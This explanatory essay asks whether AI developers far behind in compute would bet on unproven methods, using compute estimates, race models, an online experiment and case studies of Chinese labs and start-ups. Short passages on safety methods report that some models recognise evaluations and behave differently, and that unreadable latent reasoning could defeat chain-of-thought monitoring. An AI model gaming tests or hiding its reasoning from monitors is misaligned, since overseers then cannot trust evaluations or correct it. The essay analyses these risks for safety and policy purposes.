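# Unproven AI methods as a route for developers far behind the leader

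## The question and the background it needs

A handful of American companies use far more computing power, or compute, than almost any other developer of artificial intelligence (AI). Developers use compute to train, test and run their systems, and researchers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. More compute has generally produced more capable AI, so a company or state with a small fraction of the leader's chips has little hope of catching up by copying the leader's method.

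A developer far behind the leader can follow slowly, stop, or try another method that might need less compute but that researchers understand less well and do not yet know how to make safe. The last option matters for policy because export controls and proposed AI treaties both work by restricting access to compute, which gives developers who are short of it a reason to try other methods.

### The established approach

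Almost all of the most capable AI systems are large language models, and developers build them in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and code, while an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, the weights, to improve the predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Mathematics and programming suit this stage well because a computer can check the answers. Since late 2024 developers have also released models that write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that scores on a combined index of many benchmarks have climbed faster since then.

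Every stage uses compute. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Developers increasingly seek gains from refinements after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers the same review.

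AI developers use compute to run experiments as well as to train their final models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments. A developer short of compute therefore cannot train the largest model and can also test fewer ideas.

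### The safety methods built around it

Developers rely heavily on behavioural tests. Before release, testers give a model tasks and staged situations and record what it does, such as whether it helps with a weapon or deceives the people overseeing it. They assume the model will behave similarly in use, but that assumption has weakened. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

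A person or a second model can also read the chain of thought for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on the task. This works only while the model does its important reasoning in words and those words reflect what drives the answer. Competition may make the first condition less likely to hold. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander treats unreadable chains of thought as something developers would rush towards if they were racing and could avoid if they weren't.

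Interpretability researchers record the numbers inside a model as it runs, look for patterns that correspond to concepts, and sometimes alter a pattern to see whether the output changes. They have developed most of their tools on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

None of these methods is reliable alone, so developers layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence in depth. Layering would help less if a new technique weakened several layers at once, which could happen because each method above depends on some feature of the established approach. Behavioural tests need a system that stays much the same after the test, chain-of-thought monitoring needs a system that reasons in words, and interpretability needs an architecture that researchers have already studied.

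### Unproven approaches

An unproven approach is a method that has not produced frontier capability and for which safety methods are immature. Both conditions can change with time; written reasoning was itself new to commercial models in 2024. Four routes are the main candidates:

- Open-ended evolutionary search repeatedly varies and selects programs or models, keeping an archive of diverse results, without a fixed end point.
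- In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round.
- Autonomous agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools and little human approval along the way.
- Some architectures are opaque to current safety tools, above all those with latent reasoning, which takes place in a model's internal numbers and not in readable words.

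Leading developers also explore these techniques, but a developer far behind might stake its whole effort on one of them, with no large conventional programme to fall back on.

### How large the gaps are

Comparisons of compute commonly use the H100-equivalent (H100e), the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts other chips to H100e by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100e. Bogaart and colleagues point out that improvements in running models can be much larger than peak speed suggests, so H100e may understate the advantage of whoever has the newest chips.

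One of the best-documented gaps in computing power today is between Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated Horinger's power capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips would fill the buildings. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s (81,000 H100e). Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power, though the uncertainty in the Horinger estimate alone allows a factor from 8 to 31. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has now.

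However, two sites are a poor proxy for two countries. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. The gap in chip production is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total compute.

A much wider gap appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race to superintelligence, make AI research public and inspect each other's data centers. The forecasters recommend this agreement without predicting that it will happen, but they do intend the consequences they describe as predictions. In one branch, a covert project hidden from the inspectors has about 500,000 H100e,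 compared with about 200 million worldwide.

| Developer, site or total | Date | Compute (H100e) | 90% range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Epoch AI |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | December 2025 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Epoch AI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | December 2025 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Epoch AI |
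| SpaceXAI | December 2025 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's Horinger site | November 2026 | 81,000 | 36,000–141,000 | Cottier and Bye |
| Covert project (assumed) | 2029 | about 500,000 | – | AI Futures Project |
| World total (assumed) | start of 2029 | about 200,000,000 | – | AI Futures Project |

The ratio of the covert project's chips to the world's is 1 to 400. But only about half of the world's chips in the scenario go to AI research, while a hidden project with no customers could use all of its chips for research, so 1 to 200 is a fairer comparison. This figure pools the research compute of every approved developer. Pooling makes sense in this scenario because they all publish their work, but it would exaggerate the gap with any single company.

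The assumed world total fits current trends. About 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. To reach 200 million three years later, the total would have to grow about 2.3 times a year, and the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has lately grown about 2.5 times a year. The covert share is much harder to estimate. The scenario's forecasters give an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of world AI compute that China could divert in the year before a deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Alexander's account uses 1.5% as the share that inspectors might fail to trace, just above the top of that range.

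These ratios don't show how much compute a far-behind developer might have in absolute terms. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024. The hypothetical covert project of 2029 has more than that, and it could draw on five more years of published research.

A developer counts as far behind only if it has too little compute, relative to the leader, to catch up by the same method. The gaps between the leading companies are much smaller. OpenAI had less than three times the compute of SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, and compute does not determine the ranking when gaps are this small. Anthropic was probably third in compute at that point, yet in November 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 got the highest score so far on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

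### Three kinds of far-behind developer

A start-up mainly lacks money. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, but a developer can rent chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for nearly all of theirs. Renting on that scale is expensive. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A start-up that rented, say, 5,000 H100s would have about one 350th of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That gap is as wide as the covert project's, but unlike the covert project, the start-up could close much of it by raising money from investors.

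A state under export controls is limited more by access to chips than by money. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Chinese factories cannot yet make up the shortfall. But *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), an investigation for the research organisation C4ADS, identified routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach Chinese users, including purchases by universities and shipment through Southeast Asia.

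Further evidence comes from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, in which Will DePue searched published model weights for numerical traces of the hardware that created them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group released since April 2026 match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the export restrictions cover. The match makes it likely, though not certain, that the companies also trained the models on Blackwell.

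China is therefore a borderline case. Epoch AI cites the leading Chinese labs as globally competitive despite having fewer resources, and a national gap of 7 to 1 may be small enough for China to follow the leader closely using the established approach. An individual Chinese company, or a state with tighter limits, could be in a much worse position.

A covert project under a treaty faces the hardest limit on chips, since each additional chip raises the risk of discovery and money cannot remove that risk. It would also work without outside testers or public criticism. It could still read what everyone else publishes, which in *AI 2040* means all AI research outside the hidden sites. Alexander reports that, by the forecasters' calculation, such a project would still need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

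### Two claims about the risk

One claim is that unproven routes are more dangerous than the established one. If such a method worked, it could produce a capable system on which existing tests and monitoring work poorly, and its developer would have little compute to spare for safety work. The rival claim is that these routes are less likely to succeed, not more dangerous. On this view, most attempts would fail, the leader would stay ahead, and the main downside would be wasted effort.

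Both claims can be true. The first is about how much harm follows if a method works, and the second is about how often it works, so an estimate of the total risk has to combine them. They conflict only over the word "merely", which implies that the routes differ only in their odds of success. Poor odds alone cannot establish that, because a method that seldom works may still be much harder to control when it does.

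What counts as success also matters, because a system can do serious damage without overtaking the leader. The established approach already produces such systems. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline experiment in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese language model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox without human input, for about $1,000 each. A rival that follows slowly using the established approach therefore poses risks too, and the first claim holds only if an unproven method would add to them.

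## When a developer that is behind would change its method

A developer with too little compute to catch up by the leader's method has several choices, and most of them involve no new technique. It can:

- follow with the established approach, offering each capability some months or years after the leader does;
- copy the leader, usually by training its own model on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation);
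- specialise in a market, language or scientific field where a smaller model can compete;
- join the leader through a merger, a licence or, between states, an agreement to share results;
- stop developing frontier AI;
- switch to an unproven approach.

Copying can narrow the gap cheaply, but a developer that learns only from the leader's outputs is unlikely to pass the leader. It could also join the leader or stop, but both options depend on what its rival does. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of technology races between states, includes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of competing firms, a firm facing a high risk of disaster relative to its profits prefers to stop, but only if its rivals stop too. If the firms cannot monitor each other well, each holds out in a war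 of attrition, hoping the others will quit first.

### A model of the choice

In a simple model of the choice between following and switching, the race ends on a fixed date, with the leader's capability at 0 on some scale. A developer on the proven route finishes g below the leader on average, and its result follows a bell curve around that average with standard deviation, or spread, s. A developer on the unproven route finishes a further d below on average, because most new methods disappoint, but its result has a larger spread, S.

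The chance of overtaking depends on the distance to the leader measured in spreads. That distance is g/s on the proven route and (g + d)/S on the unproven one, and the smaller number gives the better chance. If only overtaking counts, switching therefore pays when

g > d·s / (S − s).

If d = 2, s = 0.5 and S = 2, the threshold is 2 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the equivalent quantities for AI.

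| Average gap on the proven route (g) | Chance of overtaking, proven route | Chance of overtaking, unproven route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 21% | 12% |
| 0.67 | 9% | 9% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 4 | practically zero | 0.13% |

At a gap of 2, switching methods makes overtaking the leader several hundred times as likely, although the developer will still almost certainly lose. On average, it will also finish 4 behind instead of 2.

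The rule for when to change methods comes from sport. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011) considers a basketball team that makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots. Shooting only threes lowers its average score by 10% but raises the variance by 90%. Against a slightly better opponent, this improves the team's chance of winning once it trails by more than about 0.39 points per remaining possession, or roughly 8 points with 20 possessions left. With 40 possessions left, an 8-point deficit is too small to justify the change. Averages matter more in a long contest because good and bad luck have time to cancel out. By the same reasoning, a developer that expects the leader to win decisively within two years has more reason to gamble on an unproven method than one that expects the race to last for decades.

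The model treats the leader's position as certain, which it isn't. If the leader's result has a spread of 1 and is independent of the developer's result, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 2. This is because the leader might do worse than expected, and a developer close behind can benefit from that without switching to an unproven method.

However, a developer that uses the leader's method may have the same good or bad luck as the leader. If larger training runs stopped producing better models, they would probably stop doing so for both. In the extreme case where their results move exactly together, the threshold falls back to about 0.58. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral 2000) models this with two laboratories that have fixed budgets and choose between research paths. Laboratories on the same path succeed or fail together, so one that is far behind has a reason to choose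 a different path even if it is slightly less promising, although this widens the gap on average. If the leader's path is much better than the alternative, both laboratories take it.

A bell curve is also a crude description of a research breakthrough, which may be all-or-nothing. Skinner found that the simple rule worked poorly for the "Hail Mary", a very long pass in American football that seldom succeeds but can win a game by itself. Suppose an unproven method has a 1% chance of overtaking the leader and otherwise produces nothing. If the proven route is the same as before, switching gives the developer a better chance of overtaking the leader once the gap exceeds about 1.2. A wide enough gap still favours the gamble, but the threshold depends heavily on a success rate that the developer can only guess.

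### Why the furthest behind may not gamble

Switching adds most to a developer's chance of overtaking, 4.7 percentage points, when the gap is slightly above 1. The benefit shrinks at larger gaps, although the table might suggest that developers become ever more willing to switch as they fall further behind. Switching also takes new software, new staff and time. If these drawbacks were equivalent to losing one percentage point of the chance of overtaking, switching would be worthwhile only for gaps between roughly 0.7 and 2.7. A developer further behind would do better to specialise, join the leader or stop.

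Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, reached a similar result in a model where two competitors can change course at any time. Each pays a running cost and chooses between steady progress and a risky move, and only the current leader can win the prize. The follower never chooses steady progress, because the leader could advance steadily too, and the follower would keep paying without closing the gap. It therefore takes the risky move, however poor the average return, until it is so far behind that it drops out. A larger prize or a lower running cost keeps it in the contest longer.

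In Liu's model, the leader usually plays safe. Scott Alexander makes a related argument that AI leaders avoid new methods while scaling works. But if the risky move in Liu's model has a moderately better average return than the safe one, and the follower is close to dropping out, the leader takes the risky move too, to finish the contest.

Hostility may also affect how a lagging state behaves. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to its rival, waits. A highly hostile state that is close enough to have a real chance cuts corners. If that state then catches up, the shared risk falls. The model is about safety more than method, but in it the temptation to cut corners is also greatest at an intermediate gap.

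The evidence on how people behave comes from fields far from AI. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at major championships between 1990 and 2006. Lifters announce the weight they will attempt, so the risk they choose can be measured separately from their success. Announced weights rose by 1.8 kg from first place to sixth, and then fell. Below seventeenth place, athletes took no significantly greater risk than the leader. The models with an exit predict this pattern.

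*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) covers funds that compete on their performance over the calendar year. Funds that led at the end of June reduced their risk relative to those in the middle, as theory predicts, but so did the funds that trailed. Their managers may have feared that a worse result would cost them clients or their jobs. A developer that is behind but still has something to lose could reason the same way.

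### What developers want besides overtaking

Few developers care only about first place. Suppose a developer can keep its customers if it finishes no more than 3 units behind the leader. At g = 2, the proven route achieves this 98% of the time and the unproven route 31% of the time. If keeping those customers is worth more than about 3.4% of the value of overtaking, the proven route becomes the better choice, which reverses the result in the table.

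The revenue has this effect only if it depends on how well the developer does. Liu also analysed a version in which the loser receives a fixed prize. In that version, a follower that stays in the contest still makes the risky move, because the prize is the same however far behind it finishes. Revenue from customers does depend on performance, since they will accept a model slightly worse than the best one if it is cheap, but won't pay for one that barely works. A start-up or a Chinese laboratory with paying users therefore has a reason to keep following the leader, which a secret military project lacks.

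Investors may want more risk than the company does. A venture capital fund with stakes in twenty companies can accept nineteen failures if the other company succeeds spectacularly, while the employees of each company have only one employer. Investors may also have little interest in another company that builds a slightly worse language model. Government funders could prefer less risk if a visible failure would embarrass them.

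The penalty d for switching methods depends on what a developer's staff already know. It is large for researchers who have spent years training language models, because much of their knowledge of data, hardware and debugging would lose its value. It is smaller for a group that already specialises in another method, and such a group might prefer its own method even if it were not behind. If founders start a company because they believe in a particular technique, a shortage of compute may have little to do with the company's choice of method.

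### How a treaty would change the choice

A treaty that limits AI development would make it harder to use many chips. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and governments can withhold, which makes them easier to monitor than data or algorithms, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). About 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that countries could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the agreement in *AI 2040*. Such sites can use as much electricity as a power plant produces, as Astral Codex Ten notes, and inspectors could trace many of the remaining chips through the sales records of Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC.

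A covert project's chance of success is therefore its chance of overtaking multiplied by its chance of escaping detection long enough to do so. At a gap of 0.4, the proven route has a 21% chance of overtaking and the unproven route 12%, so a project that faced no risk of detection would stay with the proven route. But if the proven route needs many chips and has a 45% chance of escaping detection, while the unproven route needs few and has a 90% chance, the overall chances are about 9.5% for the proven route and 10.4% for the unproven one. The risk of detection then makes switching slightly better, even though the gap alone would not.

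The effect depends on the unproven method needing fewer chips. A method that requires thousands of large experiments before it works would offer no protection. Having few chips also slows the search for a better method, which increases d. A project that recruits well-known researchers may still attract attention, however little electricity it uses.

A treaty could also affect how much a covert project gains by following the leader. According to a reply in *Additional Research for Plan A*, a discussion of the background work for *AI 2040*, algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not, so the plan lets approved projects advance mainly by adding compute and heavily limits algorithmic progress. These limits leave a covert project with less to copy, which should slow it down. They also widen the gap on the proven route, which in the model makes switching to an unproven method relatively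 more attractive. The overall danger could still fall, because a wider gap lowers the chance of success on both routes.

Openness would weaken the incentive to race among the approved developers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three equal laboratories that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of catastrophe. If every laboratory published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. The model covers only the choice of speed, but the same reasoning applies to a risky method whose benefits everyone would share immediately. A covert project that used the published findings without sharing its own could still get ahead, so it would still have a reason to try a risky method.

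### An experiment with an artificial AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) comes closest to testing these incentives in an AI setting. People recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps at the end won a prize worth £2.

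Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rate was 56% in both groups. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. After seeing the early results, they added a group with a maximum risk of 10%. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the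 time, significantly more often than players in the other two groups, so people did respond to a large enough difference in risk.

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, which the researchers designed after the registered hypotheses had failed. The clearest pattern in that analysis is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The evidence on race position is weaker. In the full statistical model, which also accounts for each player's first choice, each additional step of lead goes with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). When the model omits the first choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113).

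Both coefficients apply only to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. After a player chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated relationship reverses, and a larger lead goes with more Unsafe choices. In simpler models that estimate one overall effect of position, the coefficient is positive but not significant at the 5% level. Position is hard to separate from past behaviour, because a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading the associations between successive rounds as causal.

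Even a robust effect of position would be only indirect evidence about switching methods. In the experiment, a player who chose Unsafe always gained 1.5 steps, and the only uncertainty was whether a winner would later lose the money. A developer that adopts an unproven method doesn't know whether it will advance at all, and on average expects to fall further behind. The gaps between players were also small. A player who fell behind could keep the gap from growing by choosing Unsafe in every later round, but a developer far behind the leader can't keep pace by any method it knows to work.

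## What developers short of compute have done

Several Chinese companies already face the choice between following the leader's methods and betting on unproven ones. They are short of chips, but they have paying users and are close enough to the leader to keep those users, so the simple model of overtaking predicts that they will follow.

### Following the leader with fewer chips

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, used the established approach to build Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The model's predecessor, Kimi K3, was a language model with 2.8 trillion weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the new version as the same base with much more reinforcement learning, which Moonshot ran jointly across hundreds of kinds of task. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it ranked above Meta's Muse Wonder, OpenAI's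 GPT-6 Astra, and models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi and DeepSeek on an index of benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Chinese developers save compute mainly by refining the standard recipe. Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts, a network with many sub-networks, only a few of which run for each word. This lets it store a lot without using all of its weights at once. DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, has the same design and uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 altered to comply with export rules. Meta had used about 31 million chip-hours on H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, roughly 11 times as many. DeepSeek estimated that its run cost about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding salaries and all earlier experiments.

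DeepSeek gave up little performance to make this saving. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks into one score, with the best result of the period set to 100. V3 scored 94.1, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier, scored 95.5.

The shortage also led DeepSeek to try a different chip supplier, though it kept building language models. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, met persistent technical failures and returned to Nvidia for training, while keeping Huawei's chips for running the finished model. Will DePue later found numerical traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in DeepSeek's weights, which fits that account.

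How far behind the followers are depends on how the gap is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached a given score and the day a developer published the weights of a model that matched it.

| Model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
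| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro in its own apps for 12 days before it published the weights, so its lag at launch was closer to 52 days. However, a follower's lag is smallest on release day and grows until its next release. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index. The lag is longer in some fields. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models.

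These figures compare open models with closed ones, which is only a rough proxy for comparing developers short of compute with those that have plenty. Amazon is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, yet Ergo was further behind than Moonshot's models. Raschka points out that the leaders may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

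The followers may be catching up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task an open model can complete has doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, and that open models are about 4.4 months behind. If both trends held, the gap would close in about 11 months, though a small change in either rate would change that estimate a lot. Customers already have a reason to accept the gap, because in September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index, at 60% of the price.

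A follower can adopt the leader's safety methods along with its training methods because both fit the same kind of model. Moonshot cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier reports that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it.

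### Chinese research on other routes

Many prominent Chinese scientists doubt that language models alone will lead to human-level AI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects their statements for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Zhu Songchun, who founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), compares the achievements of Chinese language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon. He wants systems that learn from little data, set their own tasks and act on built-in values. Others want to give AI a body or a simulated environment to learn in, or to copy the brain more closely.

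Some of these objections are out of date. Zhu listed mathematical reasoning among the abilities that language models lack, but reinforcement learning has since made them very good at it. Not all the critics act on their doubts, either. Tang Jie, who argues that human-level AI needs to be embodied in the world, founded Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai and develops the language model GLM-5.3.

It is harder to tell how much effort goes into the alternatives. Hannas and colleagues searched for papers since 2021 with Chinese lead authors that dealt with both general AI and language models. They found 78, discarded 15 as off topic and identified 24 that address the weaknesses of language models. But several of the 24 propose improvements to language models, such as more efficient ways to fine-tune them, rather than alternatives. A policy that Beijing's city government issued in May 2023 gives a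 better idea of priorities. Of the five items in its section on general AI, four concern large models and one new paths.

Wuhan has gone furthest in using the alternatives. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects there. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone began an AI platform for the city's industry. In 2022 Peking University opened an institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator". The simulator models a society of millions of people using data about real individuals and public services, and is meant to help officials foresee the effects of their decisions. Its developers hope that AI that interacts with such a setting will keep learning and become more general.

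The Wuhan projects still use large models. The city's AI Computing Center hosts Zidong Taichu, a model that reportedly has 100 billion weights. The center's capacity grew from 100 petaflops in 2021 to 400 in September 2024, and the city expected its computing centers to reach a combined 30,000 petaflops in 2025. If those figures refer to 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about one petaflop, the AI center had the capacity of about 400 H100s and the city expected to have that of about 30,000. The citywide total, which Wuhan's hospitals, factories and laboratories share, would be well under half the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site.

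A shortage of chips did not cause this line of research. According to the chronology in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, BIGAI dates from September 2020, two years before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Zhu was not reacting to ChatGPT either, since it appeared a month after the restrictions. Some of the critics complain that language models need too much computing power, but they also object to the models' poor reasoning, forgetting and false statements.

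Another motive is political. A language model's outputs are hard to censor reliably, and Hannas and colleagues argue that an AI driven by values the state has chosen would appeal to the Communist Party. There are also commercial reasons. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) finds that China supports AI in robots and drones both as a business and as a path to general AI. Export controls may since have made officials more willing to fund such work, but they did not start it.

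### SpikingBrain

One Chinese project does give limited resources as a reason for its design. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) set out to build efficient language models on Chinese chips. The team works mainly at the Institute of Automation, whose director, Xu Bo, is among the critics CSET quotes.

SpikingBrain changes two parts of a standard transformer. A transformer compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. The smaller SpikingBrain model, with 7 billion weights, instead alternates between layers that keep a running summary of fixed size and layers that use only the most recent 4,000 or so words and word fragments. Its computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text.

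The other change imitates nerve cells, which stay silent until their input passes a threshold and then send a pulse, or spike. SpikingBrain converts each internal number x into a whole number of spikes, s:

s = round(x / V), where V = (average size of the numbers in that layer) / k.

The threshold V is the average size divided by k, a number the designers choose. If the average size is 0.8 and k is 2, V is 0.4, so a value of 0.9 becomes two spikes and a value of 0.1 becomes none. About 69% of the possible spikes never occur. Specialised chips can save energy by adding spikes instead of multiplying numbers, and can stay idle when no spikes arrive. Ordinary graphics chips process every position regardless, so they gain little from this.

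Pan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model and a 76-billion-weight mixture of experts on hundreds of C550 chips from the Chinese company MetaX, with runs that stayed stable for weeks. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, which Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion words and word fragments, and changed its architecture while keeping most of what it had learned. They used about 150 billion words and word fragments, around 2% of what they say a comparable model normally needs. That figure excludes the data Alibaba used to train the original model.

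Both conversions scored below the original on all five benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the smaller model scored 65.8 against 74.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, and the larger one 73.6 against 75.3. The versions tested still used ordinary numbers, without spikes. With an input of 4 million words and word fragments, the smaller model began its answer more than 100 times as fast as Qwen, though Pan and colleagues had to extrapolate Qwen's time for inputs beyond 2 million. They made the comparison on Nvidia H100s.

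The successor is smaller and took less compute to train. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3-4B into a model with 5 billion weights. The work, including a version that handles images, took fewer than 7,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, or under nine days on 32 of them. The model keeps more than 95% of Qwen's average performance on general benchmarks and starts answering about 10 times as fast when the input is 4 million words and word fragments long. The energy savings on brain-like chips have only been simulated, with power use falling by 46.5% to 48.1%.

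SpikingBrain is useful engineering for a laboratory with few chips, but it is not an attempt to overtake other developers. It gets its abilities from a conventional model, and the team taught the first version to reason in words using examples produced by DeepSeek's method. The team also trains it with the standard method of adjusting weights, though Xu has suggested that biological learning rules might one day replace that method. Kimi K3 has about 560 times as many weights as SpikingBrain2.0. Nobody has yet published a spiking model near the frontier, so the evidence does not show whether the approach would work at that scale.

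### Start-ups with a different method

Outside China, most departures from the leading laboratories' approach come from new companies, several of which are built around AI systems that do AI research.

In June 2026, before it had a product, Mirendil announced that it had raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation. Its founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, left Anthropic in December 2025. They want to sell a system that designs experiments, searches for good settings, evaluates models and runs the next round of training, so that a biology laboratory, for example, could build its own model without a machine-learning team. As Dina notes in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (2026), the largest laboratories already automate this work internally and forbid outsiders from using their models to do the same. The leaders therefore use the same method as Mirendil, with far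 more compute.

Jeff Dean, for many years the most senior engineer in Google's AI research, started Discovery Loop in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. By early December it had raised $1.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). Its agents run experiments, study the results and use them to change the company's models and infrastructure. The company says that, with a staff of 43, it has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, or about 45 a day. That shows a high degree of automation, but not how much any loop improved the models or infrastructure.

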